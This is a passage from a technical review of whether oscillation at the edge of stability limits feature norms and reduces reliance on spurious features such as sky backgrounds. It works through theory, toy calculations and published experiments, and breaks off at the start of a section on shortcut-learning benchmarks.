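The mathematics supports part of the argument. Theory explains well why oscillation stops the loss from curving ever more sharply, and in simple models this also limits how strongly a network responds to a feature. The mathematics gives much less support to the claims that the response keeps growing under gradient flow and that a network with a larger response relies more on the feature.

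### Rosenfeld and Risteski's two-layer model

Rosenfeld and Risteski analyse a linear network with two layers. Every input contains ordinary features x, and a small share of inputs also contain an opposing signal x_o, whose entries are either all positive or all negative, with equal probability. The target is βᵀx plus a term that grows with the size of x_o, whatever its sign. The network computes

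f = c(bᵀx + b_oᵀx_o)

The bracket is the last hidden representation and c is the readout. Giving x_o a positive weight helps on the inputs where the signal is positive and hurts equally on those where it is negative. Averaged over all inputs, the loss L satisfies

2L = ‖cb − β‖² + α(c²‖b_o‖² + 1)

where α is the average squared size of the opposing signal. (The formula is exact when all the entries of b_o are equal.) The first term is the error on the ordinary features. The second is the cost of the opposing signal, which is lowest when b_o is zero. The best network therefore ignores the signal completely.

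Rosenfeld and Risteski prove two theorems about gradient flow in this model when the opposing signal is sufficiently strong. According to Theorem 3.1, the sharpness starts between α and 3α, then falls exponentially, as does b_o. According to Theorem 3.2, the sharpness then climbs to at least ⅝‖β‖α, because the curvature along b_o is αc² and the readout c has to grow for the network to fit β. By then the network hardly uses the opposing signal, but a small change in b_o would raise the loss steeply.

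The theorems therefore derive progressive sharpening. They do not derive growing feature norms, because under gradient flow b_o obeys

db_o/dt = −αc²b_o

The right-hand side always pulls b_o towards zero, and the hidden response to the signal shrinks with it, so gradient flow removes the opposing feature in this model. Large steps can bring the feature back. Once the curvature αc² exceeds 2/η, b_o changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. With a curvature of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a leftover weight of 0.001 grows to about 0.058 in ten steps.

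Rosenfeld and Risteski do not prove what happens during the oscillation, but in their simulation the feature returned. A small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images followed the same sequence. In the equations, the growth of b_o brings the oscillation under control by adding α‖b_o‖²c to the gradient for c, which pushes the readout down until the curvature falls below 2/η.

The paper acknowledges that its model has no "partially useful" signal, such as a sky that favours planes 70 to 30, and suggests that capturing one may require a more complex model. Making the signal useful is not enough to make the hidden response to it grow. If the best value of cb_o is a positive number m instead of zero, gradient flow settles at b_o = m/c, so the hidden response still shrinks as c grows to fit the other features.

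### A model in which large steps shrink the response

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied a model closer to the sky example. The loss depends only on the product of two weights, which can stand for a response h and a readout w. The model covers the case where a feature appears equally often in two classes, so the best value of hw is zero.

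Under gradient flow, h² − w² stays constant. If the response starts larger than the readout, w falls to zero and h ends at the square root of that constant. The sharpness there is h², with the loss scaled so that its curvature at hw = 0 is 1. If h² exceeds 2/η, gradient descent can't settle at this point. w jumps back and forth across zero, and h shrinks until h² is about 2/η. For example, if h² − w² starts at 25, gradient flow ends with a response of 5, while gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 ends with about 4.5.

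Ahn and colleagues prove this for a broad class of loss functions, so it is a rigorous example of oscillation shrinking a response. But under gradient flow the response falls slightly instead of growing, because h² has to drop by as much as w². The product hw is also zero at the end of both runs, so neither network relies on the feature, even though one has a larger response.

The same paper links oscillation to better predictions in another task. Each input has 200 entries of random noise, one of which also contains a signal, and the label is the sign of that signal. The network can filter out the noise by learning a negative bias, which makes its units respond only to large values. Ahn and colleagues found that test accuracy increased with the learning rate, even when every run had the same training time. In a simplified model of early training, they proved that the bias stays close to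 zero at learning rates below a threshold of 8π/d², where d is the number of entries, and becomes clearly negative above it. For 200 entries, the threshold is about 0.0006.

In this task, oscillation shrinks the network's average response to noise. That response pushes the output the same way whatever the label, much like an opposing signal, and shrinking it improves generalisation. However, noise carries no information about the label, whereas sky carries some. The network also has only three adjustable weights and a structure designed for the task.

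### How oscillation limits sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain more generally why training at the edge of stability doesn't diverge. Let q be the distance of the weights from the valley floor along the direction of greatest curvature, and let d be the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. When only one direction is unstable, each step changes them by approximately

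qₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηdₜ)qₜ

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + η(a − ½g qₜ²)

Here a is the rate at which training would sharpen the valley without any oscillation, and g is the squared length of ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness. The equations produce a repeating cycle:

- While q is small, the sharpness rises by ηa per step.
- Once it passes 2/η, d is positive, so q changes sign at each step and grows.
- When q² exceeds 2a/g, the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than training raises it.
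- The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation and show that it has the same mathematics as a predator-prey model. The downward push on the sharpness depends on q², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so the effects of opposite swings don't cancel out. Over longer stretches, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

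Cohen and colleagues average over the swings to obtain a smooth path, which they call the central flow. If σ² is the average of q², and time is again the number of steps multiplied by η, the path obeys

dw/dt = −[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Without the second term this is gradient flow. The oscillation adds a penalty on sharpness, whose strength follows from the fact that sharpness stays at 2/η:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

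The swings are thus just large enough to cancel the sharpening that gradient flow would cause.

In the earlier example, where the response to sky had size 10, the gradient for the response averaged about 0.008 over the two sides of the swing. The formula gives about 0.0079 at the midpoint, with 0.0015 from the ordinary gradient and 0.0064 from the penalty.

In experiments on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the path of gradient descent, including when several directions were unstable at once. It was less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes in the loss, which were more common with cross-entropy, could also reduce its accuracy.

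This theory supports the idea that oscillation acts as a regulariser, but the penalty is on sharpness. It shrinks the response to sky only if that response contributes to the sharpness and shrinking it is an effective way to reduce the sharpness. The theory also doesn't show that a less sharp network generalises better. Cohen and colleagues chose not to focus on generalisation because the best results usually also require small random batches, which their analysis doesn't cover.

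Researchers proposed several other continuous-time models in 2026. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive steps as the ends of a rod that moves and changes length. In one example, where the loss flattens away from the minimum, the rod settles at a fixed length without its midpoint moving, so training becomes stable even though the average weights stay the same. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses three linked equations for the centre, direction and size of the swings, and derives the limit on sharpness instead of assuming it. Regis and Chewi later showed in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) that the central flow is an average of rod flow over a longer timescale. These models describe the path of the weights more precisely, but their equations have no separate term for reliance on a feature.

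### A worked example with sky

A small calculation shows what a limit on sharpness means for the feature norm. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20% of training images show sky, and 80% of those are planes. The sky enters the network with strength s = 10. A weight u turns it into a hidden response us, and a readout weight v turns that response into a logit for "plane":

z = u·v·s

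The loss on these images is lowest when the network gives "plane" a probability of 0.8, which requires z = ln 4, or about 1.39. For a single image, the curvature of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so here it is 0.16. Including the share of images with sky and the effect of each weight on z, the sharpness at the minimum is

0.2 × 0.16 × s²(u² + v²) = 3.2(u² + v²)

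Many pairs of weights give the same logit but very different feature norms |u|s, as the table shows.

| Feature norm | Readout weight v | Probability of "plane" | Sharpness | Stable at rate 0.1 (limit 20) | Stable at rate 0.0005 (limit 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 80% | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | 0.058 | 80% | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.014 | 80% | 320 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.003 | 80% | 5,120 | No | No |

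The feature norm can reach at most about 25 at a learning rate of 0.1, about 112 at 0.005 (the rate in some of Rosenfeld and Risteski's captions), and about 354 at 0.0005. Step size can therefore greatly affect the feature norm, but all four networks rely on sky equally. Removing the sky from an image lowers the logit by 1.39 in each, which reduces the probability of "plane" from 80% to 50%.

The limit is looser for rarer features. If only 2% of images showed sky, a learning rate of 0.1 would allow a feature norm of about 79. This matters because Rosenfeld and Risteski describe opposing signals as features of a small fraction of the data.

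Oscillation can also increase the feature norm. The formula for sharpness is symmetric in u and v, so a network can exceed the limit because its readout is too large. With v = 3 and u = 0.046, the feature norm is only 0.46, but the sharpness is about 29. At a learning rate of 0.1, oscillation would reduce v to about 2.5, and u would rise to keep the logit at 1.39, bringing the feature norm to about 0.55.

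Which weights shrink in a real network depends on how the sharpness is spread across its layers. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that, after the first few steps, the sharpest direction in their ResNet-18 lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer. In the two-weight example, the later weight shrinks when the early one oscillates, so by analogy, oscillation in the ResNet should mainly shrink later layers. These include both the layers that produce the last hidden representation and the readout, so either the feature norm could fall or the readout could shrink.

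### Where could continued growth come from?

A feature norm may not reach a high limit set for it. In the sky example, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, as in the model of Ahn and colleagues. If u starts at 1 and v at 0, the feature norm starts at 10 and ends at about 10.1. It stops growing there because both gradients are zero once the probability reaches 0.8.

In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved a similar rule for much larger networks. Under gradient flow, for each unit in a fully connected ReLU network, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights never changes. The difference between the total squared weights of consecutive layers is also constant, including for convolutional layers. One layer therefore can't keep growing while the next shrinks to compensate. With finite steps these differences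 can drift, although Du and colleagues show that the drift stays small for one simple problem if the steps shrink fast enough. The theorem doesn't cover networks with batch normalisation, such as the VGG that Rosenfeld and Risteski used for their gradient-flow comparison.

In a network the theorem covers, continued growth has to come from something besides the fit to sky. One possible source is a layer that several features share. Suppose an earlier weight a multiplies the signals for both sky and beaks, so that the logit from sky is a·u·v·s and the hidden response is a·u·s. As the network learns to use beaks, a grows. If a rises from 1 to 3, the feature norm for sky rises from about 10 to 30. The planes and other images with sky still balance at a logit of 1.39, so v falls to about a third of its earlier value. The balance rule holds here too, because v was small to begin with and u hardly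 has to change.

This version reproduces the pattern that Rosenfeld and Risteski reported, without any increase in reliance on sky. The norm grows at both learning rates until it reaches 25. Training at 0.1 then starts to oscillate, while at 0.0005 the norm keeps growing.

The shared weight in the paper's two-layer model is the readout, which comes after the hidden representation, so the hidden response shrinks. A shared weight before the representation makes the response grow instead. Experiments are needed to determine which effect dominates in a deep network.

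The other possibility is that the loss is still falling. With cross-entropy, the weights in every layer can keep growing even after the network classifies every training image correctly, and the response to sky may grow along with them.

### When would reliance on sky fall?

As long as sky is the only feature the network can use, the best logit is 1.39 at any learning rate. In the example, a network with u = v reaches that logit with a sharpness of 0.89, so the limit on sharpness would rule it out only at learning rates above about 2.25. Oscillation at a learning rate of 0.1 can change how the network divides the logit between u and v, but it doesn't bias the network towards a smaller logit.

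Reliance on the sky falls only if another feature takes over, and even a good one may not be enough. Suppose the network learns to recognise the object's shape, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time for both classes. The best prediction then adds or subtracts about 2.94 for the shape, but still adds 1.39 for the sky because the shape is sometimes misleading. Against the sky, a plane shape gives a 98.7% probability of "plane", and a bird shape gives 17%.

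The result changes if the shape identifies every training image correctly. Let the shape contribute +m to the logit for planes and −m for birds. The two groups then balance at a sky logit z that satisfies

0.8/(1 + e^(z + m)) = 0.2/(1 + e^(m − z))

When m is 0, the solution is again 1.39. It falls to about 0.73 when m is 3 and approaches ln 2, or 0.69, as m grows further. The network's use of sky therefore falls by half, and sky's share of the total logit shrinks. This also happens under gradient flow, because the calculation doesn't involve the learning rate.

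Oscillation could still matter if it helped the network discover the shape sooner, or made sky harder to use while the network was learning. Rosenfeld and Risteski similarly suggest that oscillation may help a network explore. But that would be a different mechanism from a limit on the feature norm, and neither their theorems nor the theory of self-stabilisation establishes it.

### Confident predictions loosen the limit

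A network that has learned the shape also becomes more confident, which weakens the limit on its response to sky. The curvature p(1 − p) is 0.16 at a probability of 80%, but about 0.01 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the largest stable feature norm in the example therefore rises from 25 at 80% to about 100 at 99% and about 316 at 99.9%. The last figure is close to the 354 that the much smaller learning rate allowed at the start.

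Rosenfeld and Risteski make the same point about logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Logistic loss curves substantially only when the network is uncertain, so large features increase sharpness less than they would with squared error, whose curvature is the same at any level of confidence. If the limit on sharpness shrinks the response to sky at large learning rates, it should act most strongly while the network is unsure about many images with sky, and weaken as its predictions become confident.

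## What can measurements of feature norm show?

The mathematics does not settle whether a network's response to sky keeps growing when training doesn't oscillate. Rosenfeld and Risteski's measurements suggest that it does, at least early in training. They are much weaker evidence that the network comes to rely more on the sky, because a feature norm can change for many reasons unrelated to reliance.

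### The original measurements

Rosenfeld and Risteski trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. During training, they fed each network plain blocks of sky blue, red, green, white and black, as well as the photograph of grass. They recorded the feature norm and the ten class logits for each probe image.

In the ResNet, the norm of the sky block rose rapidly, and by steps 27 to 30 the predicted probability of "plane" was jumping up and down from step to step. The norm then declined slowly over a run of 5,000 steps. Rosenfeld and Risteski take this decline as a sign that the network was downweighting the sky and learning to use other features. They describe the results for the other probes as similar, but the plots for red, green and grass end at about 800 steps, so those plots show less of any slow decline.

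Oscillation's role in the early rise is unclear. In the ICLR version of the paper, Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute the growth to both the initial phase and the oscillation, but in another version they mention only the initial phase. If oscillation did contribute, it can enlarge a feature norm as well as shrink it.

The text gives no figures for the norms, but the scales of the plots indicate their rough size. For the ResNet, the highest labelled value is 20 for sky, 14 for white and black, 10 for grass, and 40 for red and green. These values are only upper limits on the norms, because each scale also has to fit a curve for the average norm over the data.

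The norms in the VGG also mostly rose and then fell, but they fell much less than in the ResNet. Rosenfeld and Risteski suspect the fall was smaller because a VGG has no shortcut connections. The difference matters because they used the VGG, not the ResNet, for the comparison with gradient flow.

For that comparison, they trained the VGG at a learning rate of 0.1 and again at a very small one. The feature norms of the two runs were very similar until the run at 0.1 reached the edge of stability. Its norms then began to decline slowly while oscillating, and the norms in the other run kept growing. Their account predicts this pattern.

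Rosenfeld and Risteski also trained the ResNet with full-batch Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The norms fell quickly, especially for grass, and the oscillation soon ended. But the plots' scales for red and green run to 60, compared with 40 under ordinary gradient descent, so those norms may have peaked higher before they fell. In a small fully connected network trained with Adam, they saw the weights oscillate smoothly along one side of the valley instead of jumping across it. If the same happened in the ResNet, a feature norm can fall quickly without the side-to-side jumps they describe in their argument.

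### Gaps in the comparison with gradient flow

The plots comparing the two VGG runs cover a training time of about 8. If time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, that is only 80 steps at a rate of 0.1, although the separate plots of that run continue to step 300. Cohen and colleagues' VGG needed a time of about 15 to fit its training data under gradient flow. The comparison therefore probably stops well before the end of training, while the claim about poor generalisation is about fully trained networks.

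The smaller learning rate is also uncertain. The text and the captions for green and grass give it as 0.0005, but the other captions give 0.005. Reaching a time of 8 would take 16,000 steps at 0.0005 and 1,600 at 0.005. The ICLR version contains the same discrepancy. The norms grew in either case, but at 0.005 the run may not have followed gradient flow throughout.

The plots also compare the two runs at equal times rather than at equal training loss, so some of the slower run's extra feature norm could come from a closer fit to the training data.

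Rosenfeld and Risteski do not report test accuracy, training loss or any measure of reliance for the two runs. Each probe has one curve per run, with no repeats from other random starts. They published image groups from several random starts, but these do not show how much feature norms vary by chance.

More runs and a longer training time would make the difference in norms more certain, but they wouldn't settle what a larger norm means.

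### Layers can trade size without changing the predictions

A ReLU unit passes positive values on unchanged, so doubling the weights that enter it doubles its output. Halving the weights that leave it cancels this change, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same for every image.

The two-weight models show that the learning rate can affect how size is divided between layers. We should therefore expect networks trained with large and small learning rates to differ in feature norm even if they rely on the sky equally.

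### Batch normalisation ties each norm to the other images

Batch normalisation rescales the output of each unit. If a unit's output for one image is a, and its outputs across a batch of images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer computes

γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned values. (In practice, a tiny constant added to σ² prevents division by zero.)

Suppose a unit outputs 5 for the sky block, while its outputs for ordinary images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalised output for the block is 3. If the unit's incoming weights double, the raw output, mean and standard deviation all double, so the normalised output is still 3. Measuring the feature norm therefore cannot detect this growth in the weights.

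The feature norm can also grow when the response to the block hasn't changed. If training makes the unit respond more uniformly to ordinary images, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the normalised output for the block rises from 3 to 6.

Step size can also affect this calculation through normalisation. Networks often normalise a single test image with running averages of μ and σ from recent training steps. The weights may change a great deal over those steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but they barely move at 0.0005. The averages would then lag further behind the network at the larger rate, which could alter the norm of a probe image for reasons unrelated to sky.

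In Rosenfeld and Risteski's VGG, two fully connected layers lie between the convolutional layers and the readout. The scale of the representation can therefore change again after normalisation, so this problem and the trade-off between layers may both affect the same measurement.

### The readout can ignore most of a representation

Whether a network chooses "plane" or "bird" depends on the difference between their logits. Leaving aside the offsets, this difference is

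z = (w_plane − w_bird) · h

where h is the last hidden representation and each w is the list of readout weights for one class. Only the part of h that points along w_plane − w_bird affects the choice.

If that difference in weights is (1, 0), a representation of (1, 20) has a norm of about 20 but favours "plane" by only 1. A representation of (3, 4) has a smaller norm, 5, but favours "plane" by 3, which is three times as much.

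In a real classifier with ten classes, the differences between logits depend on at most nine independent directions in the last hidden representation, which typically has hundreds of dimensions. A response to sky could grow in all the other directions without changing any prediction.

Rosenfeld and Risteski's plots suggest such a gap. The table gives the lowest and highest labelled values on the scales for five of the six probes.

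| Probe | Feature norm, run at 0.1 | Feature norm, both runs compared | Logits, run at 0.1 | Logits, very small rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 to 14 | 5 to 20 | −4 to 6 | −3 to 4 |
| White | 4 to 14 | 5 to 20 | −2 to 4 | −2 to 1 |
| Red | 4 to 16 | 5 to 22 | −4 to 6 | −3 to 2 |
| Green | 6 to 16 | 5 to 25 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 2 |
| Grass | 4 to 14 | 5 to 20 | −4 to 6 | −4 to 4 |

For every probe, the plots that include the very small learning rate have a larger axis range for the norm but a smaller one for the logits. If norm growth had translated directly into stronger predictions, the logit range should have been larger too. This is only a hint, because the plots of the run at 0.1 cover a longer training time and include its oscillations. But the logits were available, and they bear more directly on reliance than the norms do.

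### Cross-entropy can make every norm grow

A small example shows how weights keep growing under cross-entropy after a network has learned its training set. Suppose that a single weight w is also the margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other one. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is close to e^(−w) when w is large. Gradient flow on that approximation gives

dw/dt = e^(−w)

w(t) = ln(t + e^(w₀))

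where w₀ is the starting value. If w₀ is 0, the weight reaches about 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000. It keeps growing for ever, more and more slowly, and the predicted class never changes.

In a deeper network, the growth is spread over the layers. If all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without offsets grow by 10%, the last hidden representation grows by 21% and the logits by 33% for every input. The norm of a sky block would rise from 20 to 24.2 and that of an average image from 10 to 12.1, so the ratio between them would still be 2.

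The ratio of a feature's norm to the average norm is therefore more informative than the norm itself. Rosenfeld and Risteski plot an average alongside each probe, so the ratio can be computed for their individual runs. But their plots comparing the two learning rates have two curves for the probe and only one for the average, so the ratio can be computed for at most one of those runs. We therefore can't tell from these plots whether the response to sky grew faster than the response to everything else.

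Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied this kind of growth in small fully connected networks and one-layer transformers. They trained them mainly on addition modulo 113, where sums start again from zero on reaching 113. Such tasks are known for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the gradient aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits, usually by scaling up the weights. Moving in that direction lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

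To test whether this growth was delaying generalisation, Prieto and colleagues removed it from each update. Where scaling up the logits means lengthening the weight vector θ, this amounts to replacing the gradient g with

g − (g·θ/‖θ‖²)θ

The networks then generalised quickly, without the long period of memorisation. So growth that changes no predictions can still harm generalisation by taking the place of more useful changes to the weights. That harm doesn't require the network to rely on any particular feature.

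In a second experiment, networks learned to generalise while the norm of their weights increased substantially. When the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16 or 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly zero, and the correct class no longer contributes to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues avoided this rounding by replacing the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows much more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance level on new examples then learned to generalise with no other regularisation. These results concern parameter norms and small artificial tasks, but they show that norms can grow with either good or bad generalisation.

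Some researchers read the feature norm as a measure of confidence. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), a paper on recognising images unlike the training data, rescales each representation to separate an image's content from the classifier's confidence about it. According to the paper, a perfect image of a cat could otherwise look abnormal just because its feature norm is unusually high. On this reading, a rising norm for the sky block might mean only that the network has become more confident in general.

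### A colour block is unlike any photograph

Rosenfeld and Risteski used plain blocks to keep other features out of the measurement. But a block has no edges, textures or objects, so the network may respond to it differently than to the sky behind a bird.

The feature norm of the sky block can rise without changing how the network responds to the images it has to classify. For example, suppose a unit's output is max(0, sky − 2 × shape), where "sky" and "shape" are 1 if the image contains them and 0 if not. The output is 1 for the sky block and max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 for a photograph of a bird or plane in the sky. If the unit's incoming weights grow tenfold, its output rises from 1 to 10 for the block but stays at 0 for the photographs.

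Studies of unfamiliar images make it hard to predict how large a block's norm should be. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that feature norms are usually lower for unfamiliar images because training with cross-entropy raises the norms for training images. It also cites face recognition work that treats the norm as a sign of image quality. But it warns that unrecognisable images can also strongly activate a network.

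*Mahalanobis++* found violations of the basic assumptions behind detectors that rely on feature norm. Halving the feature norms of unfamiliar images was alone enough to make a standard detector accept all of them as familiar. *Mahalanobis++* suggests that small norms may explain why the detector sometimes misses simple artificial test images.

The grass photograph avoids some of these problems because it is a real image, but Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge that its other contents could affect the results. A better probe would be a set of real photographs with and without sky. Subtracting one group's average representation from the other's would cancel out much of what the groups share, including any part of the representation that is large for every image.

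### Measures that come closer to reliance

Reliance is a difference between two predictions. To measure how much a network relies on the sky in a photograph x, one needs a second version x′ with the same object and a different background. If z is the logit for "plane" minus the logit for "bird", the network's reliance on the sky in that photograph is

R = z(x) − z(x′)

The feature norm of a block involves neither a comparison of this kind nor the object that competes with the sky.

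Consider a network whose last hidden representation has three entries. The first responds to sky, the second to a beak, and the third to brightness. The readout weights for "plane" minus "bird" are (0.5, −1, 0). A bird against the sky gives (4, 3, 12), which has a norm of 13, and z is 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1, so the network correctly predicts "bird". The same bird against a dark wall gives (0, 3, 5), with a norm of about 5.8 and z = −3. The sky shifts z by 2 towards "plane", but most of the difference in norm comes from brightness, which has zero weight and so doesn't affect the prediction.

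Researchers can get at that figure of 2 in several ways:

- **Logit contributions** multiply the sky's part of the representation by the readout weights. In the example this is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Unlike the norm, the answer stays the same if the representation grows and the readout shrinks to match. It still rises if all the logits grow, so it needs comparing with the contributions of other features.
- **Feature swaps** replace the background in real photographs and record the change in z, or how often the predicted class changes. This is the most direct measure, but a badly cut-out bird has visible edges, and the new background brings associations of its own. Grass, for instance, may suggest a frog.
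- **Ablation** removes the sky's direction from the representation. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, h becomes h − (h·u)u. In the example this sets the first entry to zero and lowers z from −1 to −3. In a real network the result can be too low if other directions also carry information about sky, or too high if the same direction helps to represent beaks.
- **Attribution** divides the output among the pixels of the input, for example by multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient of the logit with respect to it. The share that falls on the background doesn't change if all the logits grow by the same factor. It does depend on the method and on the choice of a reference image. (The next section covers comparisons of attribution across learning rates.)

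The number of predictions that change in a swap also depends on how strong the other evidence is. If the beak entry in the example were 1 instead of 3, the network would choose "plane" against the sky and "bird" against the wall. The sky would contribute 2 with either beak entry, but only the network with the weaker response to beaks would make a mistake. Large learning rates could therefore reduce errors by strengthening the response to beaks, even if the sky's contribution stayed the same.

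Any of these measures, applied to Rosenfeld and Risteski's two VGG runs at the same training loss, would show whether the network with the larger norm relies more on the sky. To show that norm growth causes the problem, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could penalise the feature norm of images with sky in the run with the very small learning rate, then check whether the network relied less on the sky and test accuracy improved. The penalty could also lower the norm without changing the predictions, if the readout grew to compensate.

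### Feature strength in a language model

A 2026 study of text classifiers measured which of two features a network uses and compared the result with the size of the network's internal response. It used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as being in Spanish or containing code, hedged claims or lies.

For each pair of features, the researchers built a training set in which both features predicted the label perfectly. In one set, the first class was all Spanish code and the second all English prose, so a classifier could score perfectly using either the language or the presence of code. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where its answer could match only one of the two features. They could build 663 such pairs and trained on each in both possible arrangements, for 1,326 contests in total.

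They trained classifiers in two main ways. Fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights, while probing left them unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage. In each contest they measured the classifier's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds it gave to one answer over the other.

The researchers could predict most of the results from a single number per feature, which they call its strength. The expected preference between two features is the difference in their strengths, much as the difference in two chess players' ratings predicts the outcome of a game. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from all the others, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probing. Language and spelling tricks such as replacing letters with digits were among the strongest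 features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

For probes, strength closely followed the size of the internal response, measured as the average difference in activations between passages with and without the feature. A short calculation explains why. Let **a** and **b** be the changes in activation that two features produce, so that the training classes have averages **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b** around a common centre. A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along the difference between these averages, which is the direction **a** + **b**. A test passage with the first feature but not the second lies at **a** − **b**, and its score is

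(**a** + **b**)·(**a** − **b**) = ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖²

The probe follows whichever feature has the larger response. If the two responses have lengths 3 and 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of the first feature. The feature-norm account requires this link between size and reliance, but the link depends on the representation staying fixed while a simple readout is trained on it.

Fine-tuning weakened the link: the size of the response averaged over a passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with strength under fine-tuning, where 1 would mean that the two gave exactly the same order. The correlation rose to 0.85 when researchers measured the response at the last token before the model's answer. Several features, particularly short strings planted in the text, influenced fine-tuned models far more than the size of their response would suggest. Where researchers measure a response can therefore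 matter a great deal, and a norm from one layer or position may miss much of what a network relies on.

Another experiment separated the response from reliance more directly. The researchers added an instruction that named the feature to use, such as the number of specific figures in the passage. In most cases the fine-tuned classifier shifted towards the named feature, but the activations for the passage itself and the results of the averaged probe hardly changed.

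The study is limited evidence about gradient flow. It started from a trained language model and did not compare learning rates. Its features also predicted the training labels perfectly, whereas a blue sky indicates a plane only some of the time. The researchers relied heavily on AI systems to run the experiments and did not review the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

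The design would still transfer easily to the sky example. Researchers could train a network on planes against the sky and birds among leaves, once at a very small learning rate and once at a large one, and stop both runs at the same training loss. They could then test both networks on birds against the sky and planes among leaves to see which feature each one follows. If the feature-norm account is right, the network trained at the small rate should follow the background more often, and by a wider margin relative to its other predictions.

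## Do larger learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features?

When training uses small random batches, larger learning rates usually make image classifiers rely less on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues found this in many datasets and networks. It is much less clear that oscillation is the cause. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that full-batch gradient descent does not bring the same benefit and may even increase reliance on spurious features. Rosenfeld and Risteski studied oscillation mostly in full-batch training.

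### Images with a built-in shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on data in which an easy spurious feature nearly always agrees with the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, the network has to recognise a handwritten digit, and the colour usually indicates which digit it is. In 2.5% of the training images, called bias-conflicting, the colour indicates the wrong digit. In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated, so a network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time.

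Their other datasets follow the same plan:

- Double MNIST shows two digits side by side. The label is the left one, and the brighter right one is the shortcut (2.5% bias-conflicting).
- MNIST-CIFAR pairs a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit (10%).
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 distorts each photograph, and the type of distortion is the shortcut (10%).
- The parity dataset consists of ones and zeros. The label depends on whether a long list contains an odd number of ones, and a shorter list provides the shortcut (10%).

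Most networks were trained with batches of 100 examples, a constant learning rate and no weight penalty until they classified the whole training set correctly, so the low-rate networks were not simply undertrained. Training some of them further, to a very low loss, barely changed their test accuracy.

The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy that Barsbey and colleagues found across learning rates. Accuracy generally rose with the rate. They left out rates at which training diverged or accuracy collapsed.

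| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
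| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the network. On both digit datasets, the learning rate changed a fully connected network's accuracy by only three or four percentage points, but changed a ResNet's by much more. On MNIST-CIFAR, the fully connected network's accuracy stayed between 35.2% and 35.4% at every learning rate, even though Barsbey and colleagues had raised the share of bias-conflicting images to 25% to make the task easier.

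They also tested a Swin Transformer, an image classifier already trained on a large photograph collection, on two datasets of real photographs. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to identify the person's gender, and the spurious feature was hair colour. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and the spurious feature was the background. Accuracy rose with the learning rate there too, but the size of the gain is unknown because the published curve has no scale. These runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so their learning rates aren't comparable with the others.

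### Did reliance fall, or did the core feature get stronger?

Higher accuracy on these tests doesn't prove that a network relies less on the shortcut, since it may only have become better at recognising the core feature.

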